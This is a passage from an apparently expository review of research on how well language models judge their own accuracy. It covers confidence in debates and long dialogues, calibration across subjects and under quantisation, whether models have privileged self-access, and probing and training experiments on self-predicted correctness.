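Models can cave in to an adviser, but Prasad and Nguyen (2025) found in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* that models grew more confident during debates. Ten models held 60 debates on policy questions, each with an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech. After each speech, both sides privately rated their chance of winning from 0 to 100. From the rebuttal on, each side had read its opponent's earlier speeches.

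Exactly one side wins a debate, so the two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100% and average 50%, whatever the speeches contain. Debates are therefore a good way to separate unstable confidence from updating on evidence. A strong rebuttal should raise one side's confidence and lower the other's by the same amount. If the average rises, at least one side is responding to something other than evidence.

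| Debates | Average confidence after the opening | After the final speech | Both sides above 75% at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% of debates |
| Between copies of one model | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Between copies told that their chance was 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | None |

Telling the models the right answer helped, but their average confidence still rose by seven points. Opening confidence averaged exactly 50% across the models, but ranged from 36% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for GPT-4o mini.

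When another prompt told models to think about why they would win and also why their opponent could, average confidence rose only from 67% to 70%. One plausible explanation is therefore that models mostly consider the arguments for their own side. By the end of a debate, they can see three speeches they have written for that side, much as Gemma 3 12B could see its own earlier answer.

Prasad and Nguyen could not reliably tell who had won, because their AI judges often disagreed, sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate, and favoured the side opposing the motion about 70% of the time. These problems don't affect the averages, but they prevent the study from showing whether the more confident side tended to be the better one. A debater's confidence in winning may also differ from a model's confidence in a fact, especially when the prompt has told the debater to argue for one side.

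When a question has a right answer, a debate can justifiably raise models' confidence, because agreement between two models is evidence. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), pairs of models debated questions about cause and effect, and their confidence in the answer they agreed on rose sharply, even when a model had taken that answer from its opponent. Some of the increase was probably justified, since in 577 cases the debate corrected a first speaker that had been more than 90% confident in a wrong answer. However, the models were also more easily persuaded by arguments that came with higher confidence. If that confidence is a poor guide to correctness, one model's overconfidence can spread to the other.

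### Long conversations and reworded prompts

Confidence can become less reliable as a conversation goes on, even without debate or persuasion. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) measured calibration error at each turn of a dialogue. The researchers tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and five ways of obtaining confidence, including stated confidence, token probability and output consistency. All three models became badly miscalibrated as the dialogue progressed, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which were better calibrated than Qwen2.5 7B at the first turn.

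Larger and more recent models also have problems, but their confidence doesn't drift in a common direction. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) tested the prediction that models become more confident over five turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 became significantly less confident, GPT-5.2 became slightly but not significantly more confident, and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed. Yet calibration error grew significantly in two of the three models. A correction such as subtracting ten points after five turns would therefore help with some models and harm others. Calibration can also change while average confidence stays steady, if accuracy changes or the model becomes less confident in its right answers and more confident in its wrong ones.

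Small changes in the wording of a prompt seem to matter less. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how robust models' stated confidence was to such changes on four sets of factual questions. A score near 1 meant that confidence barely changed. The average score was 0.986 when the researchers reworded the request for an answer and 0.913 when they reworded the request for confidence. Models with up to 32 billion parameters were less robust, particularly when they had to choose among verbal expressions of confidence.

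These scores are only partly reassuring, because a model that rates nearly every answer 95 will easily pass a test of rewording. Ratings can also shift when the request changes in other ways, such as using a different scale. GPT-4o's average confidence on SimpleQA was 87% or 25%, depending on whether it had to answer the questions while rating its confidence.

Prompts that ask a model to check its answer have a similar weakness. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) studied models that judge their own answers in a second step. Whether this helped depended on the task, the model family and the wording of the prompt. The wording mattered most on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The researchers compared only two variants of the prompt, too few to show which wordings work best.

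### Subject matter

A model's confidence may also be more informative in some subjects than in others. In the *Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli compared the AUROC of the 33 models across the six groups of subjects, with 250 questions in each.

| Group of subjects | Average AUROC | Models for which it was highest | Models for which it was lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 | 15 | 0 |
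| Factual recall | 0.703 | 7 | 5 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 | 4 | 9 |
| Humanities | 0.688 | 4 | 4 |
| Natural science | 0.662 | 1 | 8 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 | 2 | 7 |

Confidence was most informative on applied subjects such as law, medicine and accounting, although the models scored lowest on them, averaging 83% correct compared with 92% in the humanities. Cacioli suggests that applied questions often depend on whether a model can recall a specific fact, whereas on a formal problem a model can reach a wrong answer through plausible steps. The study did not test this explanation.

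Applied subjects scored significantly higher than every group except factual recall, after correction for the number of comparisons. No other groups differed significantly. A rule such as "check every answer below 90%" will therefore probably catch errors less efficiently in mathematics or science than in law, at least on questions like these.

A single model's profile of scores across subjects is often unreliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.889 on applied questions and 0.485 on natural science, which is no better than guessing. To test whether such profiles are stable, Cacioli split the questions at random into two halves, calculated each model's six scores from each half and correlated the two sets. The median correlation was 0.16, whereas a stable profile would give a correlation near 1.

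Half the questions give a noisier profile than all of them, and psychologists have a standard formula to allow for this:

$$r_{\text{full}} = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

With $r = 0.16$, the estimated reliability is about 0.27, so testing the same model on another 1,500 questions of the same kind would probably produce quite a different profile. By contrast, a model's overall AUROC was fairly reliable, with a correlation of 0.87 between halves across the 33 models.

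This rules out using the *Atlas* to say in which subjects a particular model judges itself well, or to choose one model for science and another for law. It also rules out attributing the shape of a profile to how a company trained its model, because the shape may be mostly chance. But models may still have stable strengths and weaknesses. Each half of a typical group contained only about ten errors per model, which is too few to reveal them. The average over 33 models is much more reliable because the noise in individual models' profiles partly cancels out.

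Gemini 2.5 Pro may be an exception, since the margins of error for its highest and lowest scores don't overlap. But it stands out partly because it had the widest spread of all 33 models, and its test ended after 981 questions. Zhipu's GLM-5 is a weaker case. Its confidence was more informative in the humanities than on applied questions, and still was when Cacioli retested it three months later. But he compared the two runs on the same 598 questions, and the original humanities score was based on three errors. The repeat shows that GLM-5 behaves consistently on those questions, but it doesn't show whether the pattern would hold on new ones.

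Even the average ranking needs some caution, because all the models answered the same questions and averaging over models can't remove the peculiarities of those questions. When Cacioli ranked individual exam subjects instead of the six groups, applied subjects no longer ranked significantly higher than formal and scientific ones. Subjects in the same group were also no more alike than subjects in different groups. "Formal reasoning" is therefore a convenient label for a set of questions, and the data don't show that models have a separate ability to monitor it.

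### Long reasoning and numerical compression

Context also includes whatever a model writes before it judges its answer. In *A trade-off between reasoning ability and metacognitive sensitivity in large language models*, Sha and colleagues compared 17 models from five series in five experiments. Larger models reasoned better but were not consistently better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and in some series the smallest models were best at this. Sha and colleagues attribute this to long reasoning that varies little between runs, which improves the answers but makes them harder for the model to evaluate. When they trained small models on the reasoning of large ones, the small models acquired the same weakness.

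This may be because a long argument for one answer contains few signs of the alternatives. The model, like the debaters, then judges its answer after reading a persuasive case for it. The errors that remain after careful reasoning may also be harder to recognise than the ones it removes. Sensitivity could then fall even if the model were as good a judge as before.

Zeng, Xuan and colleagues found in *Thinking Out Loud* that training on reasoning, including reinforcement learning, can improve the calibration of stated confidence. This result and the seemingly opposite one above can both be true, because calibration can improve without sensitivity, for instance if accuracy rises to match a stated confidence that never changes.

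Confidence might also change even when the text stays the same. Developers often save memory through quantisation, which means storing a model's parameters with fewer digits. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) gave Llama 3 8B the same 3,000 trivia questions at full 16-bit precision and in a compressed format of about five bits. He measured how well token probability identified right answers in four subjects.

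| Subject | AUROC, compressed | AUROC, 16-bit | M-ratio, compressed | M-ratio, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.710 | 0.680 | 0.61 | 1.54 |
| History | 0.669 | 0.672 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Geography | 0.629 | 0.668 | 1.21 | 0.80 |
| Science | 0.619 | 0.643 | 1.35 | 1.44 |

Arts ranked last among the subjects by M-ratio in the compressed model but first in the 16-bit model. Cacioli reports a rank correlation of 0.00 between the two models' M-ratio rankings, though the correlation calculated from the published figures is −0.2. The subjects ranked in the same order by AUROC in both models. Cacioli concludes that compression changed the M-ratio's estimate of task performance more than it changed how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

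The M-ratio may not be meaningful here, because these were open trivia questions and the objection that led Cacioli to withdraw his M-ratios elsewhere also applies to them. The stable AUROC order isn't strong evidence either, because there are only four subjects and the 16-bit scores for history and geography differ by just 0.004. The experiment does show that a dramatic change in a model's apparent self-knowledge can come from the measure.

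Compression may still affect calibration. Cacioli cites earlier work in which a stronger, four-bit compression lowered models' confidence in right answers and increased calibration error, especially on questions where the original model was unsure. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* compares compression with other ways of weakening a model, such as using a smaller model, damaging its memory or cutting its reasoning short. How well confidence held up depended strongly on where the model's ability came from, not just on how much accuracy it lost.

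## Whether models know themselves or only how hard a question is

A model can be good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones without using any information about itself. Some questions, such as the exact date of a minor software update, are hard for almost every model, and others are easy for almost all of them. A model that gives high confidence on the easy questions and low confidence on the hard ones will have an AUROC well above 0.5, but so would an outside observer who rated the same questions. Shared difficulty is the part of a confidence judgement that reflects how hard a question is for models or people in general. To do better than the observer, a model needs privileged access, which is information about its own states that an observer with the same evidence does not have.

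### The sceptical argument

The case against self-knowledge in language models goes roughly like this:

1. Self-knowledge requires information that an outsider lacks.
2. Outsiders can predict whether a model's answer is right as well as the model can.
3. So the model has no knowledge of its own reliability.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) supports something like the first premise with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She can now say whether she has a fever, but anyone else who reads the thermometer can too, so she isn't introspecting. Song and colleagues propose that an AI system introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same or less computation.

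That seems reasonable as a definition of introspection, but a lot of useful self-knowledge is of the thermometer kind. A student who knows from her marks that she is bad at geography has learned something true about herself, which helps her decide which answers to check. A model that flags hard questions is similarly useful to a user who can't tell which ones are hard. But if the model detects only the difficulty shared across models, it can't warn the user that another model would do better on a particular question. So the argument can at most show that models lack privileged access to their reliability.

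An outsider can predict a model's errors as accurately as the model does while using different information. Suppose each flags 60 of the model's 100 wrong answers and raises equally many false alarms. Their scores are equal, but if only 40 of those errors were flagged by both, the model caught 20 that the outsider missed. A better test is whether the model's own judgement or internal state improves a prediction that already uses everything the outsider has. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed a test of this kind when Ackerman controlled for Gemini's guesses and for surface cues.

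### One scale of difficulty for twenty models

The broadest evidence for the second premise comes from Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*. They tested whether a model can judge what it in particular can do, without doing it first. They asked 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to say yes or no to whether they could answer a question before attempting it, then compared each reply with whether the model got the question right. The questions came from six benchmarks. Three test knowledge: SQuAD (general-knowledge questions, here without their usual passages), MMLU-Pro and LegalBench. The other three test mathematics and scientific programming.

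Yes-or-no answers are hard to compare across models because some models answer yes much more readily than others. Suppose one model answers yes to 90% of questions and another to 50%, and the second never answers yes where the first answers no. They may rank the questions in the same order, yet the ordinary correlation between their answers is only 0.33. Moran and Whiting therefore used the tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that each model has a hidden, continuous level of confidence and answers yes when that level passes the model's own cutoff. The correlation between the hidden levels in this example would be 1.

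Twenty models give 190 correlations in confidence between pairs of models. Factor analysis is a way to find a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could account for these correlations. If every model's confidence depended on one shared sense of difficulty, a single factor would explain most of the variation. If each model drew on knowledge of its own strengths, the variation would be spread over many factors.

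On SQuAD, the first factor explained about 55% of the variation in confidence and the second far less, so the models differed mainly in how readily they said yes. On MMLU-Pro and LegalBench, three or four factors mattered. In mathematics and programming, no single factor dominated. Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory because the data didn't fit the method's assumptions.

A single factor explained about 68% of the variation in which SQuAD questions the models got right, so even models with perfect self-knowledge would mostly agree in their confidence. A common factor in confidence is therefore not a fault in itself. To show self-knowledge, a model's confidence must also follow its own performance on the questions where models differ.

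To check this, Moran and Whiting gave each question a score on the main confidence factor and another on the main performance factor. They then removed the questions that nearly all or nearly none of the models got right, along with those that nearly all or nearly none said they could answer. The correlation between the two scores fell from 0.59 to 0.23 on SQuAD, from 0.38 to 0.19 on MMLU-Pro, and from 0.21 to zero on MATH, a set of competition problems. The models' shared sense of difficulty therefore seems accurate mostly on questions that are trivial or impossible for all of them.

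The filter itself causes part of the drop, however, because removing extreme cases lowers almost any correlation. If both scores followed bell curves and correlated at 0.59, dropping the top and bottom tenth on each would reduce the correlation to about 0.34, and dropping the top and bottom fifth would reduce it to about 0.18, even though the underlying relationship between confidence and performance had not changed. The fall to 0.23 is therefore weak evidence that models use the wrong cues on contested questions, though it does mean that their shared signal helps little there.

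Moran and Whiting found one clear exception when they asked models that had solved a problem with extra help whether they could have solved it without that help. On MATH, the correlation for these judgements fell only from 0.36 to 0.34.

### Whether the more confident model does better

Moran and Whiting's second method compares models two at a time. Let $c_A$ be 1 if model A says it can answer a question and 0 if it says it can't, and let $y_A$ be 1 if it gets the question right and 0 if it doesn't. Pairwise calibration is the correlation, over all questions, between

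$$c_A - c_B \quad\text{and}\quad y_A - y_B$$

Difficulty that affects both models equally cancels out of these differences between them. If Claude predicts that it can answer a question and Gemini predicts that it can't, the measure tests whether Claude does better on it. The measure is a rank correlation called Kendall's τ, which is 0 if there is no relationship and 1 if the rankings agree perfectly.

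The average was 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. Both are slightly above chance. But a weak model is wrong more often than a strong one, so if it also says "no" more often, the score will be positive even if its answers don't predict which questions it will miss. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every benchmark except MATH. They conclude that Claude's judgements about itself fit Gemini's results about as well as they fit Claude's.

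They also directly tested an outsider, defined as the average of all the models' single yes-or-no judgements. For each benchmark, they picked one or two models, asked each about every question 20 times, and used the share of yes answers as that model's confidence.

| Questions | Model | AUROC of its own judgements | AUROC of the average of all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 |
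| SQuAD | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| LegalBench | Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| MATH | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Omni-MATH | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| SciCode | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.66 |

In every row, the average predicted a model's correctness at least about as well as the model itself did, which supports the second premise. But averaging cancels out the errors of individual models, so the average could predict better even if each model had a little private information. The comparison doesn't show whether adding the model's own judgement to the average would have improved the prediction.

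The yes-or-no format is another limitation. Models that say yes to nearly every question rarely disagree with each other, and a small difference in confidence doesn't show up in the answers unless it crosses the cutoff between yes and no. Moran and Whiting's results are strong evidence about what models report when asked whether they can answer, but weaker evidence about what information they have.

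### The exception in mathematics

On MATH, pairwise calibration averaged 0.072, exceeded 0.3 for several pairs, and was no lower among models of similar accuracy. Moran and Whiting found that nearly all of this apparent self-knowledge came from pairs in which only one model's post-training had focused on reasoning. The median score for those pairs was 0.129. Neither pairs of two reasoning models nor pairs of two other models showed a significant relationship.

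This was because, as their responses showed, the reasoning models often solved the problem when asked only whether they could, then answered yes or no according to how the attempt had gone. The other models had to guess. Cao and colleagues avoided this problem by forbidding any working-out before the rating.

Whether solving a problem first should count as self-knowledge depends on the purpose. It can give the user a well-founded answer, but only after the model has done the work that judging in advance was meant to save. Solving first also isn't privileged access by Song and colleagues' definition, because a third party could give the model the same problem and observe the same attempt using the same amount of computation.

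### How agreement can hide a private signal

A model's internal activity might contain information that its yes or no leaves out. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for it in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They recorded each model's activity at the end of a question, before it began to answer, and trained a probe to predict whether the answer would be right. They trained other probes to predict the same model's correctness from a different model's activity on the same question. If a model has private information about its reliability, the probe trained on that model's own activity should predict better.

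Across all questions, a model's own activity was mostly no better than another model's for predicting whether the model would answer correctly. Only Gemma's own activity gave an advantage, and only on factual questions. But Gemma's activity was usually also the best outside source for predicting whether the other two models would answer correctly, so Gemma may simply represent questions better.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that this comparison could not have detected private information even if it existed, because the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Suppose Qwen's activity shows that Qwen has stored a certain fact. Llama has usually stored the same fact, so a probe of Qwen's activity can predict Llama's success without any access to Llama. Because of this problem, called the agreement confound, that probe may do as well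 as a probe of Llama's activity, even though each uses a signal private to one model.

The researchers therefore trained the probes on all questions but scored them only on those where one model was right and the other wrong. The probe reading a model's own activity was significantly better on these questions for all three models in all three factual question sets, but it had no advantage in mathematics.

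The advantage on factual questions was about 5%, but this is easy to misread. It is a share of the improvement that was still possible:

$$\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{own}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{other}}}{1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{other}}}$$

In a second analysis, which added the larger Qwen3 32B, AUROC rose by 0.015 to 0.034 for the three original models. Gemma's gain on TriviaQA was 0.034, or 6.8% of the maximum possible gain, which implies a rise from about 0.50 to 0.53. By the same calculation, all three models' own probes scored between roughly 0.50 and 0.57 on contested factual questions. These figures are averages over the network's layers, including early ones with no signal. But even the best layers stayed below 0.6, so the private signal, though real, is very faint.

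Even these small gains may overstate the advantage, because scoring only disagreements handicaps the outside probe. During training, the probe could learn that Llama tends to be right when Qwen recalls the fact. On the questions where the two models disagree, Llama is wrong whenever Qwen is right, so the same clue misleads the probe. Consistent with this, some outside probes scored slightly below 0.5. This casts doubt on the size of the advantage more than on the existence of private information, because the clue could hardly mislead the probe unless Qwen's activity contained something specific to Qwen.

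The difference between facts and mathematics makes sense, because whether a model has stored a particular fact depends on its training, so two models can differ on it for reasons that nobody could find in the question. The difficulty of a mathematical problem depends more on its structure, which any competent model can detect. The advantage on factual questions was absent in the early layers, appeared between a quarter and two fifths of the way through the network, and grew from there, which is consistent with it coming from memory retrieval.

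Part of the correctness signal seems to be familiarity with names. When Ashuach and colleagues replaced each factual question with a list of its names and nouns, probes kept 54% to 75% of their advantage over guessing.

The second premise therefore narrowly fails for factual questions. Kadavath and colleagues' trained estimates suggest a similarly small effect, since they were only slightly higher on questions the model itself could answer than on questions only another model could answer. The premise holds so far in mathematics, but the evidence comes from fairly small models, and on one of the two sets of problems each pair of the original models disagreed on only 142 to 216 questions.

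### Why the signal may not reach the report

Moran and Whiting's result is compatible with Ashuach and colleagues'. A probe learns from thousands of marked answers which patterns of activity go with being right. The model may never have been trained to connect those patterns to the words "yes" and "no". Even if the patterns have some effect on its answer, shared difficulty is a much stronger signal and could easily decide it. Moran and Whiting also found that the wording of a model's reasoning about its confidence sometimes predicted correctness better than its yes or no did.

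Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, gave a clear example of a model that could use information but not report it. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as picking a washing machine for Gregor Samsa. Each character had randomly generated preferences about features such as noise and price. The training data showed which choices were correct but never described the preferences. The researchers then asked the model, in a separate conversation, how much each feature mattered to the character.

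Early in training, the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its descriptions of those preferences had a correlation of only about 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, the figures rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to describe anything.

The improvement coincided with the network storing the preferences five or six layers earlier. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the model's existing machinery for putting things into words can use the information only if it is available early enough. A second experiment supports this. A 14-billion-parameter model that couldn't describe its preferences accurately did markedly better when the researchers confined training to its early layers.

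The researchers had trained these preferences into the model, so the result may not carry over to knowledge of one's own reliability. Still, the private signal that Ashuach and colleagues found is strongest in the later layers, where information should be hard to report if Atkinson and colleagues' explanation is right. Testing this would require measuring the depth of the signal and the quality of the model's reports together.

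### The wider dispute over privileged access

Researchers have also looked for privileged access to things other than correctness. In the best-known positive result, Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. It did so better than a second model trained to predict the first model's behaviour, though this advantage was often limited to simple tasks. Van Duijn and colleagues explain that the result suggests the model has internal information that its behaviour alone doesn't reveal.

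*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey's report on experiments with Claude models, interprets such results cautiously. A model has privileged access to the concepts it has learned, so it can predict its own behavior better than another system could. It could work out what it would do by starting to do it, without being aware of how it processes anything.

Song and colleagues tested whether four models from OpenAI and Google could judge their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their choice of tokens is. Each model wrote a sentence and then judged whether its temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the actual setting. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's from its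 text.

This is a hard test because the software applies the temperature after the network has computed its scores. The only internal clue would be that the chosen tokens were ones the model had given low probabilities. A model could miss that and still have useful information about whether it remembers a fact. The other negative result that van Duijn and colleagues describe, also from Song's group, is harder to dismiss because it concerns token probabilities, which the network itself computes. Models' statements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own token probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

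Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) found some evidence of self-knowledge in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 models on decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease. A model explained its decision, and other models used the explanation to predict what it would decide in a slightly different case. The researchers then replaced the explanation with one by a model from a different family that had made the same decision. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations removed 35.9% of the prediction errors, while those from other families removed 31.7%. The models' own explanations also removed more errors in the other four families, by 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points.

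An outsider could therefore supply most, but not all, of what made the explanations useful. Some of the difference may come from the written reasoning, which only the model itself had access to. That can't explain the 1.7-point difference for Google's Gemma 3 models, because they don't reason before answering.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined several positive results and found simpler explanations. In one of the original experiments, the prompt contradicted something a model knew, for example by giving Rome as the capital of France. The model had to predict how strong its original belief was, on a three-level scale measured from its internal activity. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time, while a simple classifier that received only the model's initial encoding of the two names was right 50% of the time. The model may have relied on a simple cue,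 such as how common the names are.

Singh and colleagues also repeated an experiment of Lindsey's in which researchers insert a concept into a model's internal activity and ask whether it notices anything. Two open models reported the insertion, but they also reported one when the researchers had only told them in the prompt that they were obsessed with something. The models still couldn't tell the two cases apart when given a third answer option for the second case, so they may have detected only that something was odd. The researchers could not run this test on the Claude models that Lindsey had used.

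Singh and colleagues argue that introspection requires not only privileged access but also that a model represent its own states as states. In their view, a simple alarm that goes off when activity is unusually high would be accurate without doing this. The added requirement matters for claims about the nature of a model's mind, but such an alarm would be enough for a model to have its own information about its reliability.

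*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can control their internal states, rather than whether they can report them. Four open models repeated one fixed sentence 50 times and after each repetition received a score based on their internal activity. The text never changed, so a model could raise its score only by changing that activity directly. Any effects were small and inconsistent. Earlier experiments had reported more control, but they let the models choose their words, and a model can easily change its activity by writing about something else.

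The positive and negative results conflict less than they appear to. Binder and colleagues and Mayne and colleagues studied what a model will do, which depends only on the model and its input, whereas whether an answer is right also depends on the world. A model could correctly predict that it would name Canberra as Australia's largest city and still fail to predict that this answer is wrong. Even if privileged access to behaviour is well established, it is therefore only indirect evidence of privileged access to reliability.

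### What models know about their identity and general ability

A model might know little about individual answers but still have a fair idea of how capable it is overall. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) tested this in December 2026 by asking the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without the background instructions that normally tell them. The models named the right family but not the right version (such as Opus 5 or Opus 5.5) or tier (such as Haiku, Sonnet or Opus).

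Their estimates of their own ability were also poor. Variengien asked models to place themselves on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Recent models generally underestimated themselves. Claude Fable 5.2 is one of the two models at the top of the index, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, but its estimate was similar to that of the much smaller Haiku 5.5.

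Variengien then gave the models access to the web and let them write code to test their abilities, but their estimates barely changed. Most of the changes came from a model working out when its training data ended and concluding that it must be a model released after that date, an inference any outsider could make.

Variengien describes these as quick experimental results, but they fit the sceptical view. He suggests that models estimate their general ability more from descriptions of models in their training text than from their own successes. Those descriptions are of older models, so the estimates would be too low for each new generation. But models are usually overconfident on individual questions, so their confidence in an answer probably doesn't come from their estimate of their general ability.

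## How a confidence report is produced, and what training changes

A model's confidence in an answer is first-order if it comes from the signal that chose the answer, and second-order if it comes from a separate evaluation after the model has produced the answer. A model needs second-order confidence to notice an error it has already committed to. Training can make confidence reports much more informative, but the errors a model can flag depend on which kind of confidence it has learned to report.

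### Why noticing an error takes a second signal

Suppose a model answering the earlier question about the 2010 Frank Rosenblatt Award gives Tanaka 45%, Sugeno 35% and the other two names 10% each, so it answers Tanaka. If its confidence is just the probability of its answer, it can correctly report that Tanaka is probably wrong, but it has no reason to switch to another name, because Tanaka is still the most likely candidate. If rereading the finished answer then gives a second estimate of 30% for Tanaka and 55% for Sugeno, the two estimates disagree, and the model can reject its own answer.

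*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) compares the two signals to recall and recognition. A person who fails to recall a name may still recognise that the one she came up with is wrong.

Researchers looked for a second signal in Gemma 3 27B, which answered 7,227 trivia questions and got 75.5% right. It always chose the most probable token, so chance played no part in its answers. The researchers then showed it each answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and let it answer again. The model confirmed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. It missed most of its errors, but by these figures about 84% of the answers it rejected were wrong.

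Among the wrong answers, the confidence Gemma had stated earlier predicted which ones it would reject (AUROC 0.74), but token probability did not (0.48). Gemma therefore had some information about its errors that was not in the probabilities that produced them. It was not simply rejecting every answer with a low token probability, which is how a first-order system could produce a similar result. On the second attempt its accuracy rose to 79.2%, although only about a third of the wrong answers it changed became right.

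Gemma was better at rejecting wrong answers that the researchers had made up, even plausible ones, with a $d'$ of 2.57 against 1.67 for its own answers. Some of this difference is expected, since a model's own errors are the wrong answers it is most prone to accept. A second-order signal also doesn't amount to privileged access, because another model could evaluate the same question and answer.

### Confidence forms before anyone asks for it

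In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) traced where Gemma's stated confidence comes from. Their prompt contained a trivia question, the model's answer, a line break, and then instructions to rate the answer, ending with a colon. After the colon, the model gave its rating without any written reasoning.

The network computes an internal state for every token at each of its 62 layers. A state can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so the state at the line break can't reflect the request for a rating. If that state already contains the model's confidence, the model must have formed it before the request. If the model works out its confidence only on request, it should first appear near the colon.

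The researchers first steered the model by pushing the state at one position towards high or low confidence, using the method from the abstention experiment on the same model. Steering at the line break raised or lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the colon also worked, but only later, in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token after the line break, or at the position just before the answer, where the network determines the answer's first token. The lack of effect just before the answer is hard to explain if the rating is a readout of the signal that determined the answer.

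The researchers next used patching. They replaced the answer's tokens with averages so that the model could no longer evaluate its answer, and its confidence fell to the lowest level. They then restored the original state at a single position and layer. Restoring the state at the line break brought back part of the confidence, and restoring it at the colon in late layers brought back nearly all of it. In a related test, putting an average state at the line break only partly disrupted the ratings.

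The researchers swapped states between questions to test whether the state at the line break already contains a judgment of confidence, rather than only a description of the answer to be judged later. When they inserted the state from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the rating fell, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. The opposite swap raised it. Both shifts were larger than those from swaps between questions with similar confidence, which measured the effect of the disturbance alone.

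Finally, they blocked some positions from drawing on others. Blocking the colon from drawing on the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. Blocking it from the line break changed about 21%, and blocking the line break from the answer changed about 20%, in earlier layers. So confidence seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

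This is good evidence that the model forms and stores a judgement early, but the line break does not hold the only copy. Blocking left most ratings unchanged, and with a longer prompt, blocking the colon from the line break had no effect. Kumaran and colleagues think the information can also travel through the instructions in between, though they describe storage and retrieval as the dominant route in their experiments.

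The same pattern appeared with numerical ratings, with mathematics and exam questions, and in the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. It also appeared in Magistral Small, a reasoning model, except that disrupting the line break alone had little effect, apparently because the written reasoning held further copies of the information.

### A richer signal is not always a better one

Six measures of token probability together explained only 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence. The model's internal state at the line break explained 38% in one analysis and about 75% in another. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, not just how readily it produced the answer.

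Yet the stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of just 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the answer's average token probability. Much of the extra information in the ratings must therefore be about something other than correctness.

In Kumaran's study of withheld answers, the internal states of Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 right after answering predicted whether the models would later withhold the answer, although nobody had yet told them that they could. The direction in the internal state associated with this decision was almost at right angles to the one associated with being correct.

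Gemma's internal state also predicted its reactions to its own errors better than its reports did. In the error-detection experiment, a probe of the line break predicted which wrong answers the model would reject, with an AUROC of 0.96, against 0.72 for the best combination of outward measures. Kumaran and colleagues found that the probe also predicted which changed answers would be right, while outward measures did no better than guessing. They take this as a sign that the model encodes whether it has the knowledge to fix an error. This signal was weak in Gemma, with an AUROC of 0.61, but reached 0.77 in Qwen.

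### Training models to predict their own accuracy

If a model has information that it reports badly, training might improve its reports. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten fairly small open models to predict, before answering, their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Accuracy on a question here means the probability the model assigns to the correct option.

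Before training, researchers asked each model for its chance of being right as a percentage. These reports had an average correlation of 0.04 with accuracy. The researchers then added a small set of adjustable parameters to each model and a probe that turned its final internal state into a number between 0 and 1. They trained both to predict the original model's accuracy. On topics left out of the training, the probe's output had an average correlation of 0.73 with accuracy.

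These two figures don't measure the effect of training alone, as Yax and colleagues point out, because one comes from a verbal report and the other from a probe. The researchers also collected the verbal reports under poor conditions. They gave the models plain text, without examples or the usual chat format, and read the percentage from the first five tokens. A probe trained on the unmodified model would be a closer comparison. The trained version can no longer answer questions, so it is a separate estimator of what the original model would get right.

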